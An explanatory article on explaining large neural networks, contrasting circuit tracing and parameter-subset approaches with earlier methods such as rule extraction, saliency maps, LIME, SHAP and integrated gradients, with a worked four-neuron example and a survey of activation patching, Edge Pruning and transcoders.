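# Explaining large neural networks: tracing circuits or finding the few parameters that matter

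## What makes a large neural network hard to explain?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. What it computes depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. A training program, not a person, sets these numbers by starting from random values and adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs fit the training data. Engineers can therefore understand the training process without knowing what the network learned. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out, by identifying a network's internal parts and working out what each one causes.

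Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read every weight and rerun every step of its computation, yet nobody can explain how a large network does most of what it does. One view is that the computation is too hard to follow from input to output. Another is that the network has too many parameters and we can't tell which of them matter.

### The parts of a network

The simplest networks consist of layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A second set of weights carries that activation to later neurons or to the output. Neurons between the input and output are called hidden neurons,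 and one run of an input through all the layers is called a forward pass. Parameters, such as the weights, stay the same from one forward pass to the next, while activations change with the input.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and sends that list through a series of layers, each of which adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens it can see, and copies over a transformed mix of what it finds there. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of ordinary neurons that works on every token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*,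 a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the stream h after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the stream once the attention heads have added their part. Apply the equation repeatedly and the stream at any depth turns out to be the token's initial numbers plus everything that any head or MLP has written so far.

Networks of this kind vary enormously in size. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M*, a small language model that runs on a phone, has 230 million parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion, about 12,000 times as many. Anyone can download both models' parameters, but reading them at one per second would take a little over seven years for the small model and about 89,000 years for the large one.

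### Why access to the weights is not an explanation

Carrying out a forward pass by hand would only reproduce the answer the network had already given. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that deep networks are fully transparent in a mathematical sense, since anyone can inspect every weight and a computer can do the sums. But we lack an interpretation of the formula in terms of the thing the network models. Duede contrasts this with simple linear regression, y = β0 + β1x1 + β2x2 and so on, where each variable stands for something that somebody measured, each coefficient gives how much that variable counts, and a person can take in the whole model at a glance.

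Duede draws on two philosophers, Kathleen Creel and John Zerilli, to make the gap more exact. Creel separates knowing which high-level rules turn input into output from knowing how the weights implement those rules. Programmers write down the rules for ordinary software, but a neural network's rules emerge in training, so the first kind of knowledge is absent, and without it there are no known rules to match the weights against. Zerilli adds that a model can be too complex for anyone to grasp as a whole, even when each part of it can be explained.

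How much this difficulty matters depends on how the network is used. Duede's main argument is that scientists can often do without an explanation. In one of his cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict an algebraic property of knots from their geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for chance, and that was reason enough to look for a theorem connecting the two. Mathematicians can check a proof of such a theorem without understanding the network. Doctors who act on a network's diagnosis have no separate proof to check, so they would want to check the network's reasons.

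### Ablation, features and superposition

Explaining a network means making claims about its parts and then testing them. The basic test is ablation, in which a researcher removes a part or overwrites its activation with a neutral value and sees what changes. Barez and colleagues call a part necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when the part is ablated. A part is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. Testing sufficiency usually takes two runs. To test an attention head that supposedly carries the name of a city, the researcher runs the network on a sentence about Rome, copies in the head's activation from a run on the same sentence with Paris in place of Rome, and checks whether the network now answers as if the sentence were about Paris.

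A part can easily be necessary without being sufficient, like one link in a chain, or sufficient without being necessary, if it has a working backup. Researchers call a subset of a network's parts and connections a circuit when they claim that it carries out a behaviour.

It is not obvious which parts of a large network an explanation should describe. Neurons are the natural candidates, but many respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a single neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are properties of the input that the network represents. A feature is often represented as a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons.

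Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. This is geometrically possible because a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Features that share neurons interfere with one another a little, which reduces the network's accuracy, but the loss is small if most features are absent from most inputs. Researchers still dispute whether this happens in large language models.

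### Two diagnoses

One view is that large networks are hard to explain because their computation is hard to follow. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an earlier model in the same family as K3.1 Pro and of the same size, has 93 layers. In a standard transformer of that depth, a signal can pass through or skip each of 186 blocks (one block of attention heads and one MLP per layer), so there are 2^186, or about 10^56, possible routes from a token to the output. The routes also interact. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) attributes the difficulty to nonlinearity, because a single unit's effect on the output depends strongly on the input and on what the other units are doing. On this view, someone with a complete list of the relevant weights would still have most of the work left, which is to find out what those weights do together. The natural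 remedy is to trace the computation for one input at a time, in units that a person can name. Tools for this include transcoders (layer substitutes in which few features are active at once) and attribution graphs (diagrams of which features influenced which).

According to the other diagnosis, following a path takes only arithmetic, but there is far too much of it, and most of it is probably irrelevant to whatever one wants to explain. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to think that a network doesn't use all its parameters on every input. First, weights that read from one direction in activation space return zero when the current activations are perpendicular to that direction. Second, a ReLU neuron with a negative sum has an activation of zero, so nothing downstream depends on it for that input. In both cases, the weights have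 no effect. For each input, it should therefore be possible to find a "subset" of the parameters that is necessary and sufficient for the output. Subsets used together across many inputs would be candidates for the network's real mechanisms.

The largest models already do some of this sorting by design. The technical report *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer holds many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Kimi K3 picks 16 of 896 experts and uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, a little under 4%, on any one token. We can therefore rule out the other 96% for that token, but the 104 billion parameters it uses remain unsorted.

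Both diagnoses rest on assumptions. Tracing assumes that the units along the path mean something, which can fail, as the neuron for cats and cars shows. The search for a subset assumes that the network divides into separately used parts. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and they remark that one has to accept philosophically that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. They put "subset" in quotation marks because a network's parameters form a single long vector with no obvious divisions, so somebody has to decide how to divide it.

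### A network with four hidden neurons

A very small network is enough to show how the two problems differ. It takes two numbers, x1 and x2, and computes

y = 2·ReLU(x1) + 3·ReLU(x2) − 3·ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x1).

The four hidden neurons are A, B, C and D, in the order of the terms. Each has two input weights, one for x1 and one for x2, and one output weight, which makes twelve weights in all. Four of the weights are zero, because each neuron uses only one of the two inputs.

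| Neuron | Activation | Output weight | Adds to y on (1, 1) | Adds to y on (−1, 1) | y on (1, 1) without this neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU(x1) | 2 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | ReLU(x2) | 3 | +3 | +3 | −1 |
| C | ReLU(x2) | −3 | −3 | −3 | 5 |
| D | ReLU(−x1) | 1 | 0 | +1 | 2 |

On the input (1, 1), paths A, B and C are active and contribute +2, +3 and −3, so y = 2. B and C cancel on every input, so removing both never changes the output. The network therefore computes 2·ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1), which takes four weights, the input and output weights of A and D. For any single input two of these are enough, because A and D are never active together. On (−1, 1), for example, D supplies the output of 1. A trace of (1, 1) alone is complete and correct for that input, but it includes two paths that jointly make no difference and omits D, which is active when x1 is negative.

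The size of the weights doesn't help identify the four that matter, because the largest in the network, 3 and −3, belong to the pair that cancels.

Ablation does better, but only if one removes the right parts together. Removing B alone moves y from 2 to −1, and removing C alone moves it to 5. Each changes the output by 3, while removing A changes it by only 2. A researcher who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that B and C matter most, and scoring each neuron by its separate contribution to the output would give the same ranking. The mistake is easy to spot here because the two cancelling terms are next to each other in a one-line formula. In a large model, the cancelling parts could be many layers apart, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

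The result also depends on what "remove" means. We can set an activation to zero, or replace it with its average over some set of inputs, since zero may be a value the rest of the network never normally receives. Suppose the inputs are just (1, 1) and (−1, 1). B's activation is 1 on both, so replacing it with its average changes nothing. The same is true of C. D's average activation is 0.5, and using that value on (1, 1), where D is normally inactive, raises y from 2 to 2.5. So on (1, 1), this test counts D as important but not B and C, the two loudest neurons. The choice of inputs also affects the result. If x1 is always positive, D is never active, and A's two weights account for the network completely.

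Bushnaq and colleagues address the problem of combinations with a stricter standard. The parts said not to matter on a given input must be removable in *any* combination, wholly or partly, without harming the output. On (1, 1) this rules out the claim that only A matters, because removing B and keeping C wrecks the answer. If the parts are neurons, then A, B and C all count, with six non-zero weights between them. But the parts need not be neurons. If the weights of B and C are treated as one part, to be removed or kept only together, that part meets the standard. The count on (1, 1) then drops from six weights to two, although the network has not changed.

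## What did earlier explainability research aim at?

When networks had only a handful of neurons, researchers were already starting to look for the few parts that matter. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky compared networks to brains, because all you see when you open one up is "a big pile of goo". They wanted to describe a network with a few rules instead of its many parameters, and they thought a simple network that was right 95% of the time could be preferable to a complex one that was always right. Much of the explainability research that followed aimed instead to tell people which parts of the input led to a particular output.

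### Trimming networks and extracting rules

Mozer and Smolensky scored each unit (an input or a hidden neuron) by its relevance,

ρ_i = (error without unit i) − (error with unit i),

where both errors are totals over the training data. Their program trained a network, removed the least relevant unit, retrained the network and repeated this a fixed number of times. Testing every unit separately was slow, so they estimated relevance from a derivative, which gives how fast the error grows as one starts to turn down the unit's output.

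In one experiment, a network was trained to distinguish eastbound from westbound trains by seven properties, such as whether a train had a long car or white wheels. Two properties were enough, but six of the seven correlated with the answer and the trained network used nearly all of them. Trimming found a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, whereas removing inputs at random would have worked 9.5% of the time. In another experiment, one hidden neuron handled a general rule and had a relevance score of 1.49, while a second handled an exception and scored 0.17. Trimming the second neuron would leave a network that follows one simple rule and is correct on 15 of the 16 possible inputs.

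Mozer and Smolensky warned against judging a unit by the size of its weights, because its effects may cancel out later in the network. But their own score measures the effect of removing one unit at a time, so it fails on the four-neuron network from the previous section. With (1, 1) and (−1, 1) as the training data, B and C score 6 each, A scores 2 and D scores 1. The program would cut D first, although the network needs it, and keep B and C, which cancel each other out. Retraining might repair the damage, but we'd then be describing a different network from the one we started with.

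Rule extraction produces a readable substitute for a trained network without changing the network itself. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) motivated this work in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* by arguing that trained networks might never reach their full potential without some way of explaining them. Some techniques, called "decompositional", derived rules from individual parts of the network and then merged them. Others treated the network as a black box and learned rules from its outputs. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, extracted if-then rules using validity interval analysis, which calculates the range of activations each unit can have when a rule's condition holds.

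*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced TREPAN, the best-known black-box method. TREPAN builds a decision tree, a series of questions about the input that ends in a classification. At each point in the tree, it generates new inputs that fit the answers so far, runs the network on them, and picks the question that best separates the network's classifications. Ordinary tree-building programs run short of examples near the bottom of the tree, but TREPAN can always generate more and use the network to classify them.

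Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and recognising stretches of DNA that code for proteins. They allowed each tree at most 15 questions. The trees were more accurate than trees that standard programs learned directly from the data, and on the DNA task they were also much smaller, averaging 10 questions against 155 for one standard program. The trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. Craven and Shavlik called this agreement "fidelity", but it only measures whether a tree gives the same answers as its network, which could reach them by a completely different route.

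### Explaining one output by its inputs

As networks grew, researchers turned to explaining single outputs. Most of the resulting methods are forms of input attribution: they give each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. (This literature usually calls the parts of the input "features", which here means something else.)

The simplest score is a derivative. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took an image classifier's score for a class, such as "dog", and computed how fast it changes as each pixel changes. Each pixel's brightness in the resulting *saliency map* is the size of its derivative, taking the largest of the three colour channels. One backward pass through the network computes the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to locate objects in a contest, without training on marked locations. All five of the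 network's best guesses had the wrong object or the wrong location 46.4% of the time, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which trained on locations.

A derivative describes only tiny changes, though. Consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although f would be 0 instead of 1 if x were 0. *Integrated gradients*, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with this by choosing a baseline input x′, such as a black image, and averaging the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input x. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives the formula as

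IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in f. In general, the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no derivatives and works on any classifier. LIME divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image. It deletes random sets of pieces, runs the classifier on each altered input, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original. The linear model is limited to a few pieces, perhaps ten, and its coefficients are the explanation.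 Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the choice of pieces limits what LIME can explain. For example, a list of image patches can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows from game theory, where Shapley values are a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the inputs as the members. Let F be the set of all inputs and f(S) the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The score of input i is

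φ_i = Σ_(S ⊆ F∖{i}) [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

In words, add the inputs one at a time, note how much the output changes when i arrives, and average over all possible orders. Suppose a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and it knows two things, the applicant's income and debts:

| Known to the model | Estimated chance of repayment |
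|---|---|
| Neither | 40% |
| Income only | 60% |
| Debts only | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

The two inputs can be added in two orders, each with a weight of ½. Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its score is ½·20 + ½·40 = 30. Debts add 10 or 30, so their score is 20. The scores add up to the full rise of 50 points, from 40% to 90%. Removing one input at a time from the full set would have given 40 and 30, which add up to 70. That test counts the 20 points that depend on having both inputs twice, while Shapley values divide them equally between the two.

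Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive score with three properties. The scores must sum to the output (relative to the starting value), a missing input must get zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. The proof doesn't define what it means for an input to be missing, a problem that also arises when ablating neurons. Lundberg and Lee average over the values the input might have had, given the known inputs. This is hard to compute, so programs often treat inputs as independent, and may then test combinations that never occur. There are also too many subsets to try, since thirty inputs have over a billion. SHAP programs therefore estimate the scores, for example by fitting a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the three properties.

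*Counterfactual explanations* describe a change to the input, usually the smallest available, that would have produced a different decision. They do not give scores. A rejected applicant might be told, "With debts €2,000 lower, you would have got the loan."

On the four-neuron network, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the derivative, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LIME's linear fit all give x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 0. A counterfactual explanation would be that raising x1 to 1.5 raises the output from 2 to 3. These results are all correct, but they would be the same if we deleted neurons B and C.

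Attribution methods are often designed to ignore a model's internal workings. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists implementation invariance among the standard requirements for such methods, which means that scores may depend only on the function the model computes, not on how it computes it. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy this requirement. It is sensible for explaining why a bank refused someone a loan, since two models that always make the same decisions should get the same explanation. But a method that meets it can't show how the network works internally.

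### Who wanted the explanations

Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, distinguish six kinds of people who might want an explanation. Engineers who design networks and developers who build them into products want to find faults. The owner of a product, such as a hospital, wants to know what it can do and who is responsible if it fails. The end user, such as a doctor, wants to know why it gave a particular output. The people whose data the network processes want to know whether it treated them fairly, and regulators and insurers have legal and ethical questions. Ras and colleagues found that most methods served experts and that explanations for lay users were largely missing. They also thought explanation methods would struggle with two of the public's main worries, biased training data and unfair outcomes.

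LIME was designed to help people decide whether to trust a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell Christian from atheist messages in an online discussion archive, and it was right 94% of the time. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", a message-header term that appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost always atheist ones. The classifier's accuracy was 57.3% on a new collection of web pages. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored lower on the original test, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the web pages. Most people who saw LIME's explanations for both classifiers picked the second as the better one, although they weren't machine learning experts and the first had scored higher on the original test.

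They also trained a deliberately bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its classifications, two of which were wrong, and 10 of the students trusted it. After the students saw which patches of the images LIME had picked out, 3 trusted it. The number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. So input attribution can expose a bad model when the fault is visible in the input and a person can recognise it as a fault.

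### Testing the explanations

An explanation can persuade people without being right, so researchers also needed tests that didn't depend on human judgement. Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method, LIME, on classifiers restricted to using at most ten words per document, so they knew which words mattered. LIME recovered over 90% of them. That is good evidence that LIME works on simple classifiers, but nobody has a known correct answer to check explanations of a large network against.

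Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. They also compared maps from a normal network with maps from one trained on randomly shuffled labels. A map that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned. Maps based on the plain derivative changed, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same picture after the upper layers had become random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. People had found these maps convincing because they neatly traced the objects in the photograph.

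A map that passes this test depends on the weights, but it can still mislead. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues (2024) proved a more general limit on using attribution scores to answer a specific question, such as whether the output would rise if an input rose slightly. The limit applies to methods that are complete and linear (linear means that the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their scores), including SHAP and integrated gradients. If the model comes from a reasonably rich class, as most neural networks do, answers based on these methods can be no better than random guessing.

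A one-input example shows why. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5) are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for x in both cases. But at x = 1, a small increase in x raises f and lowers g. The score correctly divides up the difference from the baseline, but people are wrong to treat it as a prediction of how the output would change if x changed further. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the question first and then running the model on altered inputs, which can work better than an elaborate attribution method.

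### Should we use simpler models instead?

Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected to this whole line of research. If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, Rudin argued, we wouldn't need the original. So an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it can't tell where. TREPAN's trees, for example, disagreed with their networks on 4% to 14% of test cases.

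Rudin proposes instead to use models that people can read in the first place. In one of Rudin's examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that American courts use. Rudin denies that there is generally a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when the data consist of meaningful variables like these. This is a strong argument against using a black box to decide on bail, but it helps much less with language models, because nobody has written a short list of rules that can translate a novel or debug a program.

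In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Zachary Lipton (2018) separated transparency from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's output without necessarily revealing how the model works. He distinguished three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, decomposable if each input, parameter and step has its own meaning, and algorithmically transparent if we understand its training procedure. A linear model with thousands of inputs isn't simulatable, so choosing a simple type of model doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow it.

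### How the aims differ

Mechanistic interpretability tries to make a network more decomposable after training. Earlier explainability methods differ from it in what they explain, for whom, by what standard and how completely.

| Approach | What it explains | Mainly for | Standard of success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule extraction | Overall input-output behaviour | Designers and users | Same answers as the network, in readable form | All inputs, approximately |
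| Saliency maps, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients | One output | Users and developers | Agreement with the model near the input, or formal axioms | One input, no internal parts |
| Counterfactual explanations | One decision | The person affected | The changed input gets the other decision | One or a few possible changes |
| Models interpretable by design | The model itself | Anyone relying on it | People can follow the actual calculation | Complete, if the model is small enough |
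| Mechanistic interpretability | Internal parts and their causal roles | Researchers and developers | Match with the network's own steps | Whole network in principle, selected behaviours in practice |

An explanation can be plausible to a user, true of the function that the network computes, or true of the mechanism that computes it. These standards are often confused. Earlier research aimed at more than plausibility; LIME, for example, explicitly requires its linear model to match the classifier's behaviour near the input. Guided backpropagation produced plausible explanations that were not true of the function. An exact Shapley value is true of the function, but it is implementation-invariant, meaning that it is the same for any two networks that compute the same function, so it cannot identify the mechanism.

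Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety requires understanding how a system works as a whole. They describe most explainability research as "divide-and-conquer", in which researchers match a separate method to each user and situation. In their view, no collection of such explanations adds up to that understanding, so we can't use them to predict what the system will do in untested situations. Their main example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Input attribution would highlight the label, but it wouldn't explain why the word outweighs the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake predictable.

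The example partly supports them. A careful tester who saw an attribution map highlight the label on a few images would already think to try other labels. The neurons also give the tester a reason to expect the same failure with words and objects that nobody has tried.

Kästner and Crook recommend working as biologists do, by breaking a system into functional parts, locating each part, intervening on it and checking the result in several ways. They treat a study of curve detection in InceptionV1, an image classifier, as a model of this approach. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how neurons in five early layers, with about 50,000 parameters, combine short lines into curves. One of them then built an artificial version by setting its weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This was a demanding test, because a network built from a mistaken account of the mechanism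 would probably have behaved differently. However, the study covers only one small ability of one network, so it falls short of explaining a whole system. Kästner and Crook respond to concerns about the size of networks by arguing that researchers needn't examine every parameter, since the same patterns recur throughout a network, and that findings about one model may carry over to others.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, offer a definition of what such work should produce. A mechanistic explanation must be:

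- model-level, so that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, which may choose words or call other tools;
- ontic, which means that it refers to things that really exist in the network and not to convenient fictions;
- causal-mechanistic, in that it goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps;
- falsifiable, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful if the intermediate values it predicts at each layer also match the network's activations. TREPAN's decision trees are close to behaviourally faithful, but they aren't designed to be explanatorily faithful.

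Read literally, explanatory faithfulness counts against the shortest correct account of what the four-neuron network computes. That account, the formula 2·ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1), always gives the right output but doesn't predict the activity of neurons B and C, which are active whenever x2 is positive. Including everything would satisfy the requirement, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't count a full trace of a forward pass as a good explanation, even though it proves that the network gives that output. Anyone who wants a short explanation has to decide which real activations to leave out.

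### Is the break with earlier research overstated?

Earlier explainability research arguably shared some of the aims of mechanistic interpretability. Mozer and Smolensky removed hidden neurons to find out which ones mattered, and decompositional rule extraction worked from a network's internal parts in the 1990s. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that some older explainability research also sought causal mechanisms, and they are happy to call that work mechanistic interpretability too. The newer field also still explains single outputs, since an attribution graph covers one input at a time.

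Williams and colleagues also think contrasting mechanism with behaviour is misleading. Researchers need to study behaviour to know what a mechanism is supposed to explain, and when they ablate a part, they judge it by its effect on behaviour. Carefully chosen inputs, including ones that make a network fail, can rule out some hypotheses about its algorithm before anyone looks inside.

Williams and colleagues disagree more seriously with Ayonrinde and Jaburi about whether a network has one correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that generalises well contains a unique explanation, which researchers try to recover. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the true one, and that the best way to divide a network depends on what we want to predict or control. If they are right, there may be no single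 answer to which parameters matter, but some accounts would still be wrong, such as any in which the four-neuron network's output depends on x2.

Mechanistic interpretability differs from earlier explainability research in its audience. Williams and colleagues describe it as serving mainly researchers and developers, and a circuit diagram is of little use to someone whose loan application was rejected. Kästner and Crook accept this and call the two approaches complementary. They also note that mechanistic research takes so much time and money that it may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high.

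EU law still protects the older aims. Ras and colleagues explain that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", in plain language. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case in which a mobile phone company had turned down a customer after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how different personal data would have changed the result, which is effectively a counterfactual explanation.

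The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both kinds of need. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role of certain high-risk systems in decisions that seriously affect them. Article 14 requires that overseers of high-risk systems can understand the systems' capacities and limitations well enough to notice unexpected behaviour and intervene. Kästner and Crook take this requirement as a reason to fund mechanistic research, although Article 14 doesn't prescribe any method. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

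## How is a path from input to output traced?

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, who traced the curve detectors in InceptionV1, defined a "circuit" as a piece of an image network whose nodes are directions in activation space and whose edges are the weights between them. Circuits of this kind were harder to trace in language models. A language model's neurons often respond to unrelated things, and its attention heads route information differently for different inputs, so the weights alone don't show which connections a given sentence uses. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers loosened the definition to cover almost any set of components whose connections they measured by experiment.

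### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run into another, as in the earlier test with Rome and Paris. Take the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1743 to 17", which a language model should complete with two digits above 43. We can score the model by the probability it gives to 44 and above, minus the probability it gives to 42 and below. With invented numbers, the experiment goes like this:

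1. Clean run: run the model on the prompt and note the score, say 0.8.
2. Altered run: change 1743 to 1701, run the model again and save every activation. The score, still measured against 43, is now 0.2.
3. Swap: run the clean prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as one attention head's output at the last token, with its value from the altered run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
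4. Measure: if the score falls to 0.5, the swap has produced 0.3 of the total drop of 0.6, so that head carries about half of the year's effect.

This has two advantages over setting the activation to zero. The replacement is a value that the network really produces, and the two prompts have the same grammar and subject, so the swap only disturbs what depends on the year. But the result depends on which word in the prompt is changed. Changing "war" to "wedding" instead of changing the year would pick out different parts of the network. Swapping one part at a time also overrates parts that cancel each other out and overlooks parts that have a backup, as in the four-neuron network.

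Researchers can also patch a single connection by changing only what one component receives from another. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues automated this with a program called ACDC, which tests each connection in turn and removes those that hardly affect the output. ACDC needs a forward pass for every connection, which makes it too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching, also from 2023, is faster because it uses derivatives to estimate the effects of all connections at once. However, derivatives describe only small changes, and the estimate for each connection ignores which other connections have been removed.

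### Edge Pruning

In 2024, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turned the search into a training problem. They leave the model's weights alone and give each connection, from component j to component i, a dial z_ji between 0 and 1. Component i then receives

Σ_j [ z_ji · y_j + (1 − z_ji) · ỹ_j ],

where y_j is component j's output on the clean prompt and ỹ_j is its output on the altered one. At 1 the connection works normally, and at 0 it carries only the altered activation. Training adjusts all the dials together, to keep the output close to the full model's while turning off as many connections as possible. At the end, the program rounds each dial to 0 or 1.

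Edge Pruning traced how GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, works out which of two people receives something. The circuit it found had 2.65 times fewer connections than the next-best method's and matched the model equally well. Edge Pruning also found exactly the right circuit in two tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, a rare case where the correct answer is available.

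Bhaskar and colleagues ran their largest test on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million connections between components, using the task of evaluating Boolean expressions such as "True and not False". Keeping 0.04% of the connections, or about 1,550, was enough to match the full model's performance. They found one circuit using prompts that gave instructions and another using prompts that gave a few worked examples. The two circuits shared 62.7% of the connections in the smaller one, and each also worked well on the other type of prompt.

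Bhaskar and colleagues found that about 1,550 connections, or 0.04% of the total, carry the difference between one Boolean expression and another. This is not the share of parameters the model needs for the task, because the connections join whole attention heads and MLPs, and keeping a single one can bring in a block with millions of weights. The other 99.96% of connections still carry activations from a similar prompt. The result narrows the search a lot, but it doesn't show what any individual connection carries or that no other circuit would work.

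### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers need units that a person can name in order to say what a connection carries. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns such units from another network's activations. It converts a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the original activations from the few that are nonzero. Training penalises it for rebuilding the activations badly and for using too many features at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, the direction in activation space that it reads, and a decoder vector, the direction that it writes.

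Sparse autoencoders show which features are present between two layers, but not how an MLP turned one set of features into the next. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains that a feature usually involves a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A path traced through the MLP therefore either includes a huge number of neurons or holds only for one input.

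Their solution was the transcoder, which learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. For an input x, it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc) and then output = W_dec·z + b_dec,

where z is a long list of features and training keeps most of them at zero. This is itself an MLP, but a much wider one, with only a few units active at a time. The hope is that each unit does one recognisable job. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) improved the design by adding a direct linear route from input to output, so that the features only have to deal with what a linear function can't. These "skip transcoders" gave more interpretable features for the same loss of accuracy.

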